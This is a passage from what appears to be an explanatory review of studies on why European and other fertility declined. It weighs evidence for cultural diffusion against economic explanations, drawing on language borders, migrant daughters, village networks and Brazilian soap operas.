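Across regions, the correlation between linguistic distance from French and marital fertility was 0.72 in 1831–1860 and about zero in 1951–1970. Spolaore and Wacziarg conclude that distance delayed the arrival of new information and norms but did not change the fertility level each region eventually reached. They therefore reject the explanation that speakers of Flemish or Basque had a lasting preference for larger families. Lasting customs did have some effect of their own, since in every period fertility was higher in regions where several generations traditionally lived together.

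A supporter of the evoked account could reply that fertility converged because conditions became more alike over the same century. Spolaore and Wacziarg partly answered this by testing whether economic conditions varied with linguistic distance from French. Within countries, literacy, urbanization, population density and closeness to coal did not, but infant mortality did to a modest degree. Language is therefore unlikely to have been only a proxy for the conditions they measured. However, they did not directly measure how much an extra year of schooling raised a child's earnings, the condition that matters most in Kaplan's theory.

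If economic incentives take effect only after the old norm weakens, as their model holds, literacy should have mattered more in regions linguistically close to French. Spolaore's earlier talk suggested that it did. Among regions close to French, the average transition date was 1853 where literacy was high and 1898 where it was low, while among distant regions the dates were 1898 and 1900. But the published article found no significant interaction between linguistic distance and any of the five economic measures. The data therefore support the claim that both language and conditions mattered, but not the way the model combines them.

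Distance to the nearest population whose fertility had already begun to fall also had a much smaller effect than linguistic distance from French. This fits poorly with the idea that each region learned from its neighbors. People across Europe may have paid special attention to France, which had great prestige, or linguistic distance from French may also reflect something besides contact.

The adoption curve is consistent with both explanations. The share of regions that had begun the transition followed an S-shaped curve, which Spolaore and Wacziarg take as a sign of social influence. They are right that it rules out regions responding to a single earlier change after fixed delays, because adoption would then slow from the start. But if schools or clean water spread along an S-shaped curve, regions responding to them independently would produce one too.

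### What the Princeton index and provinces can hide

All of these dates depend on *Ig*. In *What Do We Know About the Timing of Fertility Transitions in Europe?*, Guinnane, Okun and Trussell (1994) showed that the index can miss the first stages of a decline, and argued that it can't support strong claims about timing. If a tenth of couples halve their births and nobody else changes, *Ig* falls by only 5 percent, so under the 10 percent rule the province's decline hasn't started. A fifth of couples would have to halve their births to reach the threshold. If other mothers are breastfeeding for less time and conceiving again sooner, the early decline could stay hidden for longer.

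Some Flemish couples may therefore have begun limiting births well before 1905. This weakens any argument that relies on exact dates, including the claim that Europe changed almost all at once. It matters less for comparing fertility levels, since the gap between 0.50 in Liège and 0.80 in Bruges doesn't depend on when either decline began.

Brown and Guinnane raised a different problem, the size of the provinces. The German study in the Princeton project divided the country into 71 areas, and the average Prussian province had more than 900,000 people. Upper Bavaria was a single area, although it contained both Munich and some of the most agricultural land in Germany. Across its smaller districts, the share of people living in towns ranged from 0 to 62 percent, while the share of Catholics ranged only from 91 to nearly 100 percent. Averaging across the province removed most of the information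 about towns but almost none of the information about religion.

This was common in Germany because religion had followed old territorial boundaries, whereas towns grew up all over the country. In Prussia in 1880, differences between provinces accounted for 69 percent of the variation in religion among districts but only 25 percent of the variation in urbanization. In Bavaria the figures were 67 percent and less than 1 percent. The table shows the results for Bavaria in 1910. Each figure is the estimated difference in yearly births per married woman between an area where no one had the characteristic and one where everyone did, with the standard error in brackets.

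| | Small districts | Provinces |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic | +0.102 (0.009) | +0.122 (0.037) |
| Living in towns | −0.084 (0.021) | −0.214 (0.223) |

When small districts are compared, the estimated effect of towns is four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When provinces are compared, the estimate is smaller than its standard error, and a researcher would find no evidence that towns mattered. The effect of religion is clear in both analyses. Comparing large provinces therefore makes a cultural explanation look better than an economic one, even if both are true.

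The same criticism applies to Spolaore and Wacziarg, who used the Princeton regions. Language, like religion, differs mainly between regions, while factories, schools and wages also vary a good deal within them. Their urbanization figures date from 1850 and their literacy figures from 1880, so these measures are even less accurate for other decades. Their finding that linguistic distance from French mattered could still be right, but their comparison of effect sizes (50 percent for language, 12 percent for literacy) probably understates how much conditions mattered.

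### Levels and changes

Brown and Guinnane also objected that much of the Princeton statistical work compared provinces at a single date, although Coale's question was why fertility changed. A province may have low fertility because its women have always breastfed for two years, but that would not explain a later decline. They preferred fixed-effects models, which compare each district with itself at other dates and so remove the effect of its permanent characteristics.

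The choice of method made a large difference in Prussia. When all the districts and years were pooled, a change from entirely rural to entirely urban was associated with 0.05 fewer births a year per married woman. When each district was compared with itself over time, the figure was 0.27. Toni Richards had found something similar in 1977 with the Princeton project's own German data. Comparing each district with itself led her to conclude that economic and social change explained most of the German decline, whereas without this method she would have concluded that it explained almost none.

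Fixed effects can also produce misleading estimates. In the same Prussian model, fertility fell where the Catholic share rose, although Catholics generally had more children. Few people changed religion, so the Catholic share rose mainly where Catholic workers moved in, which was where industry was growing. The estimated effect of Catholicism therefore apparently reflected economic growth. Brown and Guinnane claim only that the Princeton conclusions are unreliable for Germany and that the same faults may affect the studies of other countries.

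Spolaore and Wacziarg can't use this method for language, because a region's linguistic distance from French doesn't change. They can partly make up for this by tracking how the effect of linguistic distance rises and falls over time. A better test would need a form of contact with France that grew in some regions but not in others.

### Workers who went to France

*Cultural Remittances and Modern Fertility* (Melki, Rapoport and colleagues, 2024), a working paper whose co-authors include Spolaore and Wacziarg, uses migration for this purpose. The French rarely emigrated in the nineteenth century, but many other Europeans went to work in France. The number of foreigners living there rose from 380,000 in 1851 to 1.13 million in 1891. Many went home after a season, and others wrote letters or returned for weddings and baptisms.

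The French census recorded migrants' countries but not their home regions, so Melki and colleagues used the birthplaces of people who later became French citizens to estimate how many migrants each region had sent about 20 years earlier. Regions that sent more people to France had lower marital fertility a few decades later. The result held when they compared each of 445 regions with itself over time, so no permanent feature of a region can account for it.

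Migrants might have changed their home regions by sending money or bringing back skills, rather than by bringing back new ideas about families. To separate these possibilities, Melki and colleagues used the large differences in fertility within France. In 1881, *Ig* was 0.27 in Lot-et-Garonne in the southwest and 0.82 in Finistère in Brittany. For the same amount of migration, fertility fell more in regions whose migrants had gone to low-fertility parts of France, as one would expect if migrants passed on what they saw. But wages may also have been higher, or the work different, in low-fertility areas, so the comparison doesn't entirely exclude an economic effect.

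The effect of migration was several times stronger for French-speaking regions than for the most distant ones. Flanders may be an example of the weaker effect. In the last quarter of the century, tens of thousands of Flemish laborers went to France every year to work on farms and in sugar refineries, yet Flemish fertility took until around 1905 to fall by a tenth. Either seasonal work among the French did little to change Flemish attitudes, or it took a generation to change them.

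### Prussia with a map

The data for Prussia are much finer than the Princeton project's provincial data. Patrick Galloway, Eugene Hammel and Ronald Lee assembled figures for 407 small districts between 1875 and 1910, and found that economic and social change clearly played a role in the decline. Goldstein and Klüsener reanalyzed these data in *Spatial analysis of the causes of fertility decline in Prussia* (2014), taking each district's location into account.

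They confirmed that both economic and cultural measures predicted the decline. But districts where births had fallen more than these measures predicted tended to lie close together, as did those where births had fallen less. Districts next to an area of sharp decline tended to have larger falls than their own characteristics predicted. An earlier version, *Culture revisited* (2010), reported the same for places along communication and transport routes, and took this as support for the Princeton project's idea of diffusion.

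Brown and Guinnane's first criticism largely doesn't apply to these results, because the study used small districts and good economic data. But the results are not direct evidence of copying. A railway carries newspapers and visitors, but also coal, factory goods and job offers, and neighboring districts may share a labor market that the data don't measure. The clustering shows that something beyond the measured conditions affected fertility in neighboring districts. The evidence for transmission would be stronger if the fertility decline had spread along the routes before wages and jobs changed there.

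Some causes are hard to classify as either ideas or conditions. Galloway (2009), in *Fertility decline and social democracy in Prussia 1875 to 1910*, argues that the growth of the Social Democratic Party, falling infant mortality and economic change all helped to lower births. Party members could spread new views about family life at meetings, but the party also favored policies that would give people practical reasons to have fewer children.

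### What started the French decline

Diffusion from France can explain why fertility later fell in other regions, but not why it fell in France first. Guillaume Blanc used family trees posted online to date the start of the French decline to the 1760s. By 1778, the writer Jean-Baptiste Moheau had noticed that the French were having fewer children. He blamed selfishness, offering both an economic explanation, that people didn't want to bear the cost of children, and a cultural one, that they no longer felt a religious or civic duty to have them.

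Blanc's own explanation is secularization, the weakening of religious authority. In 1791 the revolutionary government required priests to accept the state's authority over the Church, and Blanc takes more refusals as a sign of stronger traditional religion. Spolaore and Wacziarg report his finding that French departments where more priests refused had higher fertility in 1831. Departments with more subscribers to Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, a central work of the Enlightenment, had lower fertility, even after he controlled for industrial output, towns and literacy.

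This is reasonable evidence that religion affected which parts of France had small families by 1831. It is weaker evidence about the start of the decline, since Blanc's measure of religion dates from about 30 years after births started to fall. Some departments may have become less religious and had fewer children for the same reason, such as closer ties to Paris.

Another proposal is that inheritance law caused the decline. Laws introduced during the Revolution required parents to divide their property equally among their children, so a couple with a small farm could keep it whole only by having few heirs. Couples could have responded to this new incentive without copying anyone. But the Revolution began in 1789, after the decline Moheau described, so the laws may have deepened or spread the decline but can't have started it. They also don't easily explain the gap between Walloons and Flemings,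 because France annexed Belgium in the 1790s and French civil law applied to both.

Better contraceptive technique is an unlikely cause of the decline, because people had known about withdrawal since biblical times, though they may have come to find it more acceptable. Schooling doesn't fit the dates well either. Village records show births falling before the Guizot Law of 1833 expanded primary schools, although local schooling could still have mattered earlier. David de la Croix and Faustine Perrin's model of ordinary economic incentives explained 38 percent of the variation in nineteenth-century French fertility over time and between regions. The rest includes data errors and every economic influence the model left out, so it can't automatically be attributed to culture.

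Secularization has the most direct support of these explanations, but no study has shown what changed in the 1760s. The French decline may have begun as a response to local conditions and then spread to places without those conditions.

### The Bradlaugh-Besant trial

In 1877, Annie Besant and Charles Bradlaugh deliberately challenged England's obscenity laws by selling a cheap edition of a medical handbook on contraception. They were arrested and convicted but won on appeal, and the case suddenly made family planning a subject of general discussion. Spolaore and Wacziarg add that the two defended themselves partly by pointing to French practice, so the trial also publicized the French example.

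Spolaore and Wacziarg report that Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon found that fertility fell in English-speaking countries after news of the trial became public, across regions with widely different economic conditions. Melki and colleagues describe Beach and Hanlon's conclusion as applying to culturally British households outside Britain, among whom the trial helped to spread both information and new norms.

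This comes closer to separating the two accounts than the dates of provincial declines do. British families abroad shared newspapers and relatives with people in England but lived in different economies. If their fertility fell when England's did, while that of neighbors from other backgrounds did not, local wages or schools would be a poor explanation. Without the comparison to neighbors, a worldwide economic change in the late 1870s could explain the decline among British families everywhere.

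The trial may have mattered more for norms than for technique. According to Beach and Hanlon, the main argument in court, and in most writing about the case, was over whether couples had a right, or even a responsibility, to choose the size of their families. A couple who already knew about withdrawal could have learned from the trial that respectable people defended its use.

It is harder to know how much of the decline the trial caused. English fertility reached the 10 percent threshold around 1892, about 15 years after the trial, and by then other things had changed too, such as the spread of compulsory schooling. Some couples may also have been ready to have fewer children for economic reasons, in which case the publicity mainly affected the timing of their decision.

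### What a language border can show

When births fall 20 years earlier on one side of a language border, and laws, literacy and local economic conditions are similar on both sides, a purely evoked explanation requires some other condition that differs across the border. In Belgium, that condition could plausibly be access to jobs. French was the main language of government and higher education for most of the nineteenth century, so a Walloon boy who learned to read could compete for posts that were closed to a boy who read only Dutch.

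Literacy may have been worth more in Liège than in Bruges, even though the two were equally literate. On Kaplan's theory, Walloon parents would then have had more reason to have few children and educate them well, even if they had never heard of French families. This could be tested with Flemish families who had learned French for work but lived, worshipped and married among Dutch speakers. The value of schooling would be the better explanation if their fertility fell when the Walloons' did, and social influence would be if it fell when their Flemish neighbors' did. But families who learned French would also have read French newspapers, which could have influenced them too, so a decline alongside the Walloons would be harder to interpret than one alongside their neighbors.

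Like the Swiss study of unemployment, comparing regions across the border can't show which part of a culture matters. Flemish fertility could have fallen later because people lacked information about birth control, disapproved of it or distrusted anything French. Spolaore and Wacziarg say they can't separate new information from new norms, although norms are more likely because the methods involved were old.

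The 70 pairs of villages are also not 70 independent tests, because they all lie along the same border, and the villages on each side shared a history and learned from one another. A single difference between Wallonia and Flanders, such as the strength of the Church, could have produced most of the 62 results in the same direction. The Catalan and Basque comparison helps because it involves different peoples and a different state. A few more such borders would add more evidence than another hundred villages in Belgium.

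## Comparing migrants, households and villages

Emigrants leave behind their country's wages, schools and death rates but keep some of their habits. If their daughters grow up in the new country and later have larger families than the local girls they grew up with, they may have learned something different at home, since both groups faced much the same prices, laws and job market. Economists call this comparison the epidemiological approach. It has an advantage over comparing the Belgian villages, because researchers can study people from dozens of backgrounds under one set of national conditions.

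### Daughters of immigrants in the United States

Fernández and Fogli (2009), in *Culture*, used the 1970 US census to study 6,774 American-born women whose fathers had immigrated from 25 countries. The women were married, aged 30 to 40, and lived in non-farming households. The study measured culture by the total fertility rate of the father's country around 1950, which depends on that country's economy and institutions as well as its people's beliefs. But an Italian immigrant's daughter who has always lived in the United States doesn't face the Italian job market. If Italian birth rates help to predict how many children she has, beliefs are a more likely reason than Italy's economy or institutions.

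Among women of similar age and education, with similar husbands, in the same metropolitan area, the daughters had on average 0.22 more children for each extra child per woman in their father's country. Women whose fathers came from countries with fertility rates of 6.5 and 2.5 would differ by about 0.9 children on average. Without adjusting for education, the estimate was 0.25, so years of schooling explained little of the association.

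At least 138 later studies used the same method, but nobody tried to replicate the original until Gay (2023). Gay rebuilt the sample to within six women and got nearly the same result. He could also repeat the analysis on women whom Fernández and Fogli had not used, because the Census Bureau had drawn two other samples of the same size from the same population.

| Women included | Number | Extra children per extra child in the father's country | Standard error |
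|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | 6,774 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Gay's reconstruction | 6,768 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Reconstruction, without Italian fathers | 4,863 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Reconstruction, without Mexican fathers | 5,929 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Same sources, women aged 40–50 | 10,732 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Second census sample | 6,694 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Third census sample | 6,804 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| All three samples | 20,266 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

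The association between ancestry and family size holds up in the new samples, though it is a little weaker. It is stronger among women in their forties, who had mostly finished having children. Fernández and Fogli also reported that women worked longer hours if more of the women in their fathers' countries had worked. That association was too weak to distinguish from zero in either new sample, and Gay found that the original sample happened to be unusual.

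The result of excluding Mexico is more worrying. Daughters of Mexican fathers made up only about an eighth of the sample, but without them the estimate falls to 0.13 and its standard error more than doubles. The remaining data are compatible with anything from no effect to an effect larger than the original estimate. The sample contains thousands of women but only 25 countries. If one high-fertility country accounts for much of the contrast between them, other distinctive traits of its emigrants can look like an effect of fertility norms.

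### Other things that immigrant parents pass on

Emigrants are not a random sample of their home country's population. If couples who left high-fertility countries already wanted fewer children than their neighbors did, their daughters' family sizes would understate the influence of the old country's norms. Selection could also exaggerate that influence. If farm laborers left the high-fertility countries and engineers left the low-fertility ones, the daughters' family sizes might reflect their parents' social class, and the regressions don't adjust for the parents' education or income.

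Fernández and Fogli adjust for the daughter's own education, but only in four broad categories. Two women with high school diplomas may have attended very different schools. If daughters of Mexican immigrants went to worse schools, or employers discriminated against them, they would have given up less income by staying at home with a baby. Their larger families would then be a response to American conditions and would not require an inherited norm. Fernández and Fogli concluded that unmeasured skills were unlikely to explain their results. The estimate without Mexico makes that conclusion less certain, because the objection is most plausible for Mexican Americans, the group that most affects the results.

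Comparing women within one metropolitan area removes differences between cities, but not between neighborhoods. A woman in an ethnic neighborhood may often hear from relatives and her parents' friends that two children are too few. She would then be learning a norm from the community as well as from her parents, which still counts as transmission. But the neighborhood may also have cheaper housing or fewer jobs for women, which could affect how many children she has without any transmitted norm. Researchers could compare women of the same origin who grew up inside and outside such neighborhoods, although the families who moved out probably differed from those who stayed.

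In *Fertility*, Fernández and Fogli tried to separate the influence of a woman's childhood home from that of her ancestral country. They used the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and counted each woman's siblings. The number of siblings and the birth rate in the country of ancestry both predicted how many children she had, so the ancestral birth rate reflects more than having grown up in a large family. This fits the idea that people also learn from others of the same origin, though the number of siblings doesn't capture everything that parents teach.

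Only about a fifth of the gap between ancestral countries remained among the daughters. The evoked account predicts this convergence because the women had lived in American conditions from birth, and the transmitted account predicts it because they had American classmates. The remaining fifth is more useful for telling the accounts apart, because a purely evoked explanation needs some condition that still differed between daughters of, say, Irish and Mexican immigrants living in the same city.

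Norms may also explain some of the other four-fifths. A national average is a crude measure of what one couple taught their daughter, and Fernández and Fogli had to assign ancestry by the father's birthplace, even if the mother came from somewhere else. Errors like these usually push an estimate toward zero, as does any influence from American friends. A weak effect of ancestry is therefore poor evidence that norms didn't matter, though a clear effect is still evidence that something persisted.

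### Migrants within France

Migrants can change the places they leave as well as the places they join. The previous section described foreigners who worked in France and went home. French people also moved around within their own country, under the same national laws, while birth rates in its départements were converging on a low level. Daudin, Franck and Rapoport (2018) examined whether the two were connected in *Can Internal Migration Foster the Convergence in Regional Fertility Rates?*

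Daudin and colleagues estimated how many people moved between each pair of départements in each decade from 1861 to 1911. A simple correlation between migration and births would not show much, since people may choose to move to places whose way of life already suits them. They therefore used the construction of railways. New lines made some journeys cheaper but not others, so they changed who moved where for reasons that had little to do with views on family size. Daudin and colleagues concluded that migrants helped to spread low fertility.

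An earlier version, *The cultural diffusion of the fertility transition*, attributed the convergence to "low-fertility norms", spread above all by people moving to and from Paris. The later version refers to "cultural and economic information", which is broader and more accurate. A maid who comes home from Paris might tell her sister that respectable couples there stop at two children, or that a girl who can read earns twice as much. The sister learns both from another person, but the news about earnings helps her respond to her own children's prospects.

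As in Prussia, though, the railways had effects besides moving people. If a line to Paris raised the value of schooling in a distant département, births could have fallen there even if no migrant ever mentioned family size.

### Education in 22 Polish communities

Comparing neighboring communities avoids relying on long-distance migrants, who are unusual people. *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues, 2014) draws on interviews with 1,995 women in 21 villages and one town in rural Poland in 2009 and 2010. The communities were close together and had similar economies, and their people shared a religion and ethnicity. About two-thirds of the women lived in subsistence farming households. Women aged 45 and over had an average of 3.8 children, compared with about 2.2 for Polish women born in 1949. Their average ranged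 from 3.0 in one community to nearly 4.8 in another.

Colleran and colleagues used a multilevel model to estimate the effects of a woman's own characteristics and her community's at the same time. They adjusted for age, farming, household wealth, involvement in the market economy and deaths of young children, and at the community level for population density, farming, average wealth and market involvement. A woman whose education was one standard deviation above her community's average had about 13 percent fewer children. Women in communities where average education was one standard deviation higher had about 18 percent fewer. The model predicted 3.25 children per woman in the least educated community and 1.64 in the most educated.

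A community's average education can predict how many births its women have even if neighbors don't influence one another. Suppose each year of a woman's own schooling lowers her births by 0.2 and her neighbors have no effect. Women in a village that averages 12 years of schooling will have, on average, 0.8 fewer births than women in a village that averages 8. Colleran and colleagues measured each woman's education relative to her own community's average, so their community effect includes this difference. Neighbors matter only if an extra year of average community education lowers a woman's births by more than an extra year of her own.

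Something about the more educated communities probably lowered births beyond the effect of each woman's own education. Community averages vary less than individual women do, so a standard deviation of the averages presumably represents fewer years of schooling, yet it went with a larger fall in births. The findings also held when Colleran and colleagues used each woman's education without subtracting the community average, which separates the community's effect from that of her own education.

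Colleran and colleagues offer several reasons to think that this was social influence. One is that women without university-level education had fewer children where more of their neighbors had it, even though their own education gave no reason to expect small families. However, the family sizes plotted for these women were predictions from a model that already included community education. The pattern therefore illustrates the main result for a particular group but isn't a separate test of it.

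Family size also varied less in the more educated communities, whether or not the women there had similar amounts of schooling. Colleran and colleagues interpret this as convergence on a shared norm. But variation in family size tends to fall whenever families get smaller. If rising costs halved the number of children in every family, families with two and six children would instead have one and three, and the gap between them would shrink from four children to two without anyone copying anyone else.

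Colleran and colleagues' third argument is that if competition in educated communities made it more worthwhile to invest heavily in a few children, highly educated women should have responded most, because they were best placed to benefit. They found no sign that community education had a greater effect on more educated women. This is evidence against that economic explanation, but not against a local condition that affected everyone to a similar degree, such as a better bus service or a clinic.

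### Who the Polish women knew

Unusually, the Polish study also mapped each woman's close contacts. Models of transmission suggest that women in more educated communities should have more friends outside the family, or that more of their contacts should be from their own generation. The study found neither pattern. Community education also had no detectable link with how many contacts a woman had or how many of them knew one another. According to *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, Colleran later found that involvement in the market economy, rather than education, was associated with looser kin networks in rural Poland.

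For each standard deviation increase in community education, a woman's contacts were about 12 percent more educated, regardless of her own schooling. Almost half of all contacts lived in other communities, so educated neighbors cannot fully explain this. A farmer's wife in an educated village could have learned about small families from a friend in another village.

Colleran and colleagues linked community education to the education of women's friends and, separately, to the number of children women had. But they did not test whether women with more educated friends had fewer children than others in the same village. They also note that they can't tell from their results whether people copied those they admired, followed the majority, or copied whoever was nearby.

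The timing of the interviews is also a problem. A woman of 60 had made her decisions about children decades earlier, and her friends in 2010 may not have been her friends in 1975. Cause and effect could even be reversed. If couples in one village had small families in the 1970s and could therefore afford to keep their daughters in school, those daughters would have raised the village's average education by 2010. Measurements from the years when the older women were having children would help show whether education and friendships changed before or after family size did.

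### First use of contraception in rural Ethiopia

*Social Transmission and the Spread of Modern Contraception in Rural Ethiopia* (Alvergne, Gibson and colleagues, 2011) has better information about timing. It covers 936 women in four villages in the Arsi zone of southern Ethiopia, where people grow crops, keep cattle and sometimes run short of food and water. The first woman to use modern contraception did so in 1995. By 2008, nearly 19 percent of women of reproductive age had used it, mostly as injections, and 96 percent had heard of it.

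Each woman named up to five female friends she talked with most, and the researchers asked husbands to do the same with male friends. Researchers in many earlier studies had asked women whom they talked to about contraception. That question can make it look as if these contacts influenced a woman's decision, because a woman who has already decided to use contraception will look for users who can advise her. Asking about ordinary friends avoids this problem. Alvergne and colleagues also recorded each household's location and calculated how far each woman lived from the nearest woman who had used contraception.

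For each year, they estimated the chance that a woman who had not yet used contraception would start. They compared this with what her friends had done by the previous year, so that any influence would run from the friends to her. They then scored different models using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit to the data and penalizes each extra parameter. An extra parameter improves the score only if it raises the model's log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by more than 1.

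Adding past contraceptive use by a woman's friends and by the wives of her husband's friends to the model as two variables raised the log-likelihood by only 0.07. Giving more weight to popular, educated or wealthy friends did not improve the fit enough to justify including friends' use. Adding distance to the nearest user raised the log-likelihood by 0.85, just short of the threshold for inclusion. The results are therefore more compatible with an effect of nearby users than with an effect of friends. Women whom many others named as friends were no more likely than other women to use contraception.

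Individual circumstances mattered much more. Each additional living child multiplied the odds of starting contraception by 1.43, and having attended school multiplied them by 2.16. The husband's cattle and the size of the harvest made no difference. Women had an average of 3.7 children when they started, which suggests that many wanted to space later births or felt they had enough.

Friends' past contraceptive use predicted a woman's own use more strongly if she had many living children, which is some sign of social learning. Perhaps these women already had a reason to avoid another birth, so they paid attention to friends who could tell them how. Alvergne and colleagues regard the effect as weak and uncertain.

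### What the Ethiopian result leaves open

The lack of an effect among friends is weak evidence against social transmission. Of the 176 women who had used contraception, about 86 percent had no earlier users among their friends. Only about two dozen had any, too few to measure a modest influence precisely. The 86 percent figure is also weak evidence, because when hardly anyone uses contraception, most new users will have no friends who do, even if such friends are very persuasive.

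Many of the "friends" were in-laws. Women most often named the wives of their husbands' brothers, and 16 percent of the women named were mothers-in-law. Half of the friends lived in the same compound. A woman might learn about injections from people she would not list among her best friends, such as a nurse, a cousin in another village or someone at the market.

Two of the stronger results could reflect transmission. The odds of starting contraception were about a fifth as high for Orthodox Christian women as for Muslim women, after adjustment for education and other characteristics, and about twice as high for women who often listened to the radio as for those who never did. Preachers and broadcasters can influence hundreds of people who never discuss the subject with one another. But the religious comparison comes from only one village, because everyone in the other three was Muslim. And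 Alvergne and colleagues knew only whether women listened to the radio at the time of the interview, which for many was years after they had begun using contraception.

Finally, the villages had few opportunities for education and no jobs outside farming, so there was no successful group with few children for others to copy. The result is therefore mainly evidence about why the first women began to use contraception, and is little evidence about what happens once half a village uses it.

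### Bangladesh and comparisons between classes of explanation

In *A model comparison approach shows stronger support for economic models of fertility decline*, Shenk, Towner and colleagues (2013) used data from Bangladesh to compare the three main classes of model. In risk models, the decline results from falling mortality; in economic models, from the rising cost and value of investing in oneself and one's children; and in cultural models, from the spread of new norms. The stronger support for economic models counts in favor of theories such as Kaplan's and against the view that the spread of norms is the main cause.

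A comparison like this depends on which measurements represent each class. Education can stand for either economic conditions or exposure to new ideas, so the same data could favor either class. Citing the Bangladeshi study, Colleran and colleagues similarly object that access to contraceptives or health care, and exposure to migrants or the mass media, can show how widely information has spread, but not whether women adopted norms from people they knew.

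The economic result may still be right. Cultural explanations would be impossible to test if their supporters could reject every measure that failed to predict births. But a comparison between classes of model tests only the measures it includes, and norms are much harder to record in a survey than bank balances.

Researchers can make the comparison stricter by deriving different predictions from each class of explanation before looking at the data. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* attempted this for 6,802 Chilean women born between 1961 and 1970, who had their children while the national birth rate was falling fast. Under the economic models, women in the highest socioeconomic positions should start having children late, have them close together and then stop, because this shortens the interruption to a career. Under the cultural models, these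 women should also start late but leave long gaps between births, and women one step below them should behave almost identically.

Women in higher positions started having children later, had shorter gaps between births and stopped earlier, as the economic models predicted. But the cultural prediction about gaps is weak, because people who copy those above them should come to have similar gaps, whether long or short. The similarity between the top group and the next is a better test of copying, although two groups with similar jobs would also have similar reasons to plan their births the same way.

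### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure different things and call all of them culture.

| Study | What the researchers tried to explain | What represented culture or contact | What it could miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández and Fogli | Number of children | Birth rate in the father's country | School quality, selective migration |
| Daudin and colleagues | Birth rates in French départements | Migration between them | News about wages, other effects of railways |
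| Colleran and colleagues | Number of children | Average education in the community | Local jobs, clinics and schools |
| Alvergne and colleagues | First use of modern contraception | Earlier use by friends and nearby women | Nurses, teachers, preachers and broadcasters |

The studies also measured different outcomes. An Ethiopian woman who spaces her births with injections may still have six children, while a Polish woman who relies on withdrawal may have two, so the start of contraceptive use is only an indirect guide to the spread of small families. The populations were also at different stages of fertility decline. Births had been falling for a century in Poland, while the Ethiopian study began with the first woman to try a modern method.

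A less obvious reason is that the studies looked for influence at different levels. A comparison between women in the same village can't detect a norm that everyone there shares. Alvergne and colleagues allowed for differences between their four villages when they estimated the effect of friends, so any norm common to a whole village would have been counted as an effect of the village. Colleran and colleagues looked for influence in the differences between communities, so they could detect a shared norm but had more difficulty separating it from shared conditions. Both results could be correct, even in the same population.

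In an imaginary village, a teacher persuades her pupils that two children are enough. One researcher compares women within the village, finds that those who went to school have fewer children, and concludes that education made their time more valuable. A second maps friendships and finds that, after accounting for schooling, friends' choices don't help predict how many children a woman has, because the women learned from the teacher and not from one another. A third compares this village with others, finds smaller families where more women went to school, and concludes that neighbors influence one another.

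If, instead of the teacher, the village had a dairy that hired only women who could read, all three researchers could get the same results even though nobody in the village had learned a new norm.

If the women who never went to school also have small families, they may be copying their educated neighbors, as Colleran and colleagues argue for the less educated women in Poland. But jobs at the dairy could also explain their small families, because although the dairy won't employ these women, it might one day employ their daughters. On Kaplan's theory, a mother who can't read still has a reason to have two children instead of five if that allows her to keep both in school. A researcher could check how these mothers treated the children they had. If they had small families but took their children out of school as early as other unschooled mothers did elsewhere, their neighbors' example would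 explain their small families much better than the prospect of a job at the dairy.

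## Television and soap operas as natural experiments

A television signal can reach a village on a known date without a new dairy, school or clinic arriving with it. The signal changes what people see before it can change what they earn, what they pay or how many of their children die. If births fall soon after it arrives, but not in similar villages that don't have it yet, television is a likely cause. Economists call this a natural experiment because who can watch depends on something unrelated to births, such as engineering or politics.

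Even if television lowered births, that alone would not show that viewers learned to prefer small families. Television might also lower births by keeping couples up late, exposing them to information about contraceptives or making them feel poor.

### Difference-in-differences

Economists estimate television's effect on births by taking the change in places that got the signal and subtracting the change in places that didn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, combines two comparisons that are each misleading alone. A simple before-and-after comparison would include declines that would have happened anyway, because births were already falling in many places when television arrived. Comparing places with and without a signal is misleading because broadcasters often reach the richest areas first, and those areas tend to have fewer births already.

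The table gives yearly births per 1,000 women in two invented towns.

| | Before the signal | Ten years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town that gets the signal | 120 | 96 | −24 |
| Town that doesn't | 140 | 122 | −18 |

Births fell by 24 in the first town and by 18 in the second, which had no television, so the estimated effect of the signal is a fall of 6. The first town's lower starting point doesn't affect this figure, because the method compares only changes.

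The method relies on the parallel trends assumption, which here means that births in the first town would also have fallen by 18 without the signal. If a factory opened in the first town in the same decade, the factory could explain the extra 6. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the signal, but they can check whether births in the two towns were falling at the same rate before it arrived.

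### Globo's soap operas in Brazil

Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991. The government had no policy of reducing births, and advertising contraceptives was illegal until the late 1970s. Over the same two decades, the share of households with a television rose from 8 to 81 percent. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) examined whether the two changes were connected by studying Rede Globo, the network that made nearly all of Brazil's soap operas, or *novelas*.

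A typical novela had 60 to 80 million viewers from every social class. La Ferrara and colleagues coded the main female character in 115 novelas that Globo showed in its two most popular evening slots between 1965 and 1999. Among characters under 50, 72 percent had no children, 21 percent had one, and none had more than three. Brazilian women in their early forties had given birth 6.4 times on average in 1970 and 4.9 times in 1991.

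Some of the writers opposed the military government and used their plots to criticize religious and traditional values. But small families were also convenient, because a novela usually follows four or five families and large ones would have too many characters to manage. The scripts showed small families but did not explicitly discuss family planning.

Politicians gave out broadcasting licenses largely to reward their allies. This helps the comparison, because rewarding an ally gives a politician no obvious reason to consider the local birth rate. La Ferrara and colleagues used the location, range and starting year of each transmitter to work out when Globo's signal reached each of 3,659 areas. The signal reached 4 areas in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991.

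Women aged 15 to 49 in areas with Globo had 0.29 fewer births than women elsewhere, after adjusting only for the national trend. Much of this gap arose because Globo had reached the more developed parts of Brazil first. The gap shrank to 0.027 births when La Ferrara and colleagues compared each area with itself across the censuses of 1970, 1980 and 1991, and adjusted for education, wealth, marriage, religion and the number of doctors and nurses.

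That measure changes slowly, because it includes births that women had long before Globo arrived. La Ferrara and colleagues therefore also took a 5 percent sample of the 1991 census and used the ages of children living at home to work out when each woman had given birth since 1980. A woman in an area with Globo was 0.6 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year, compared with an average chance of 10 percent. Two more years of schooling was associated with a reduction of about the same size. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) report the same main findings in the journal version, also called *Soap Operas and Fertility*.

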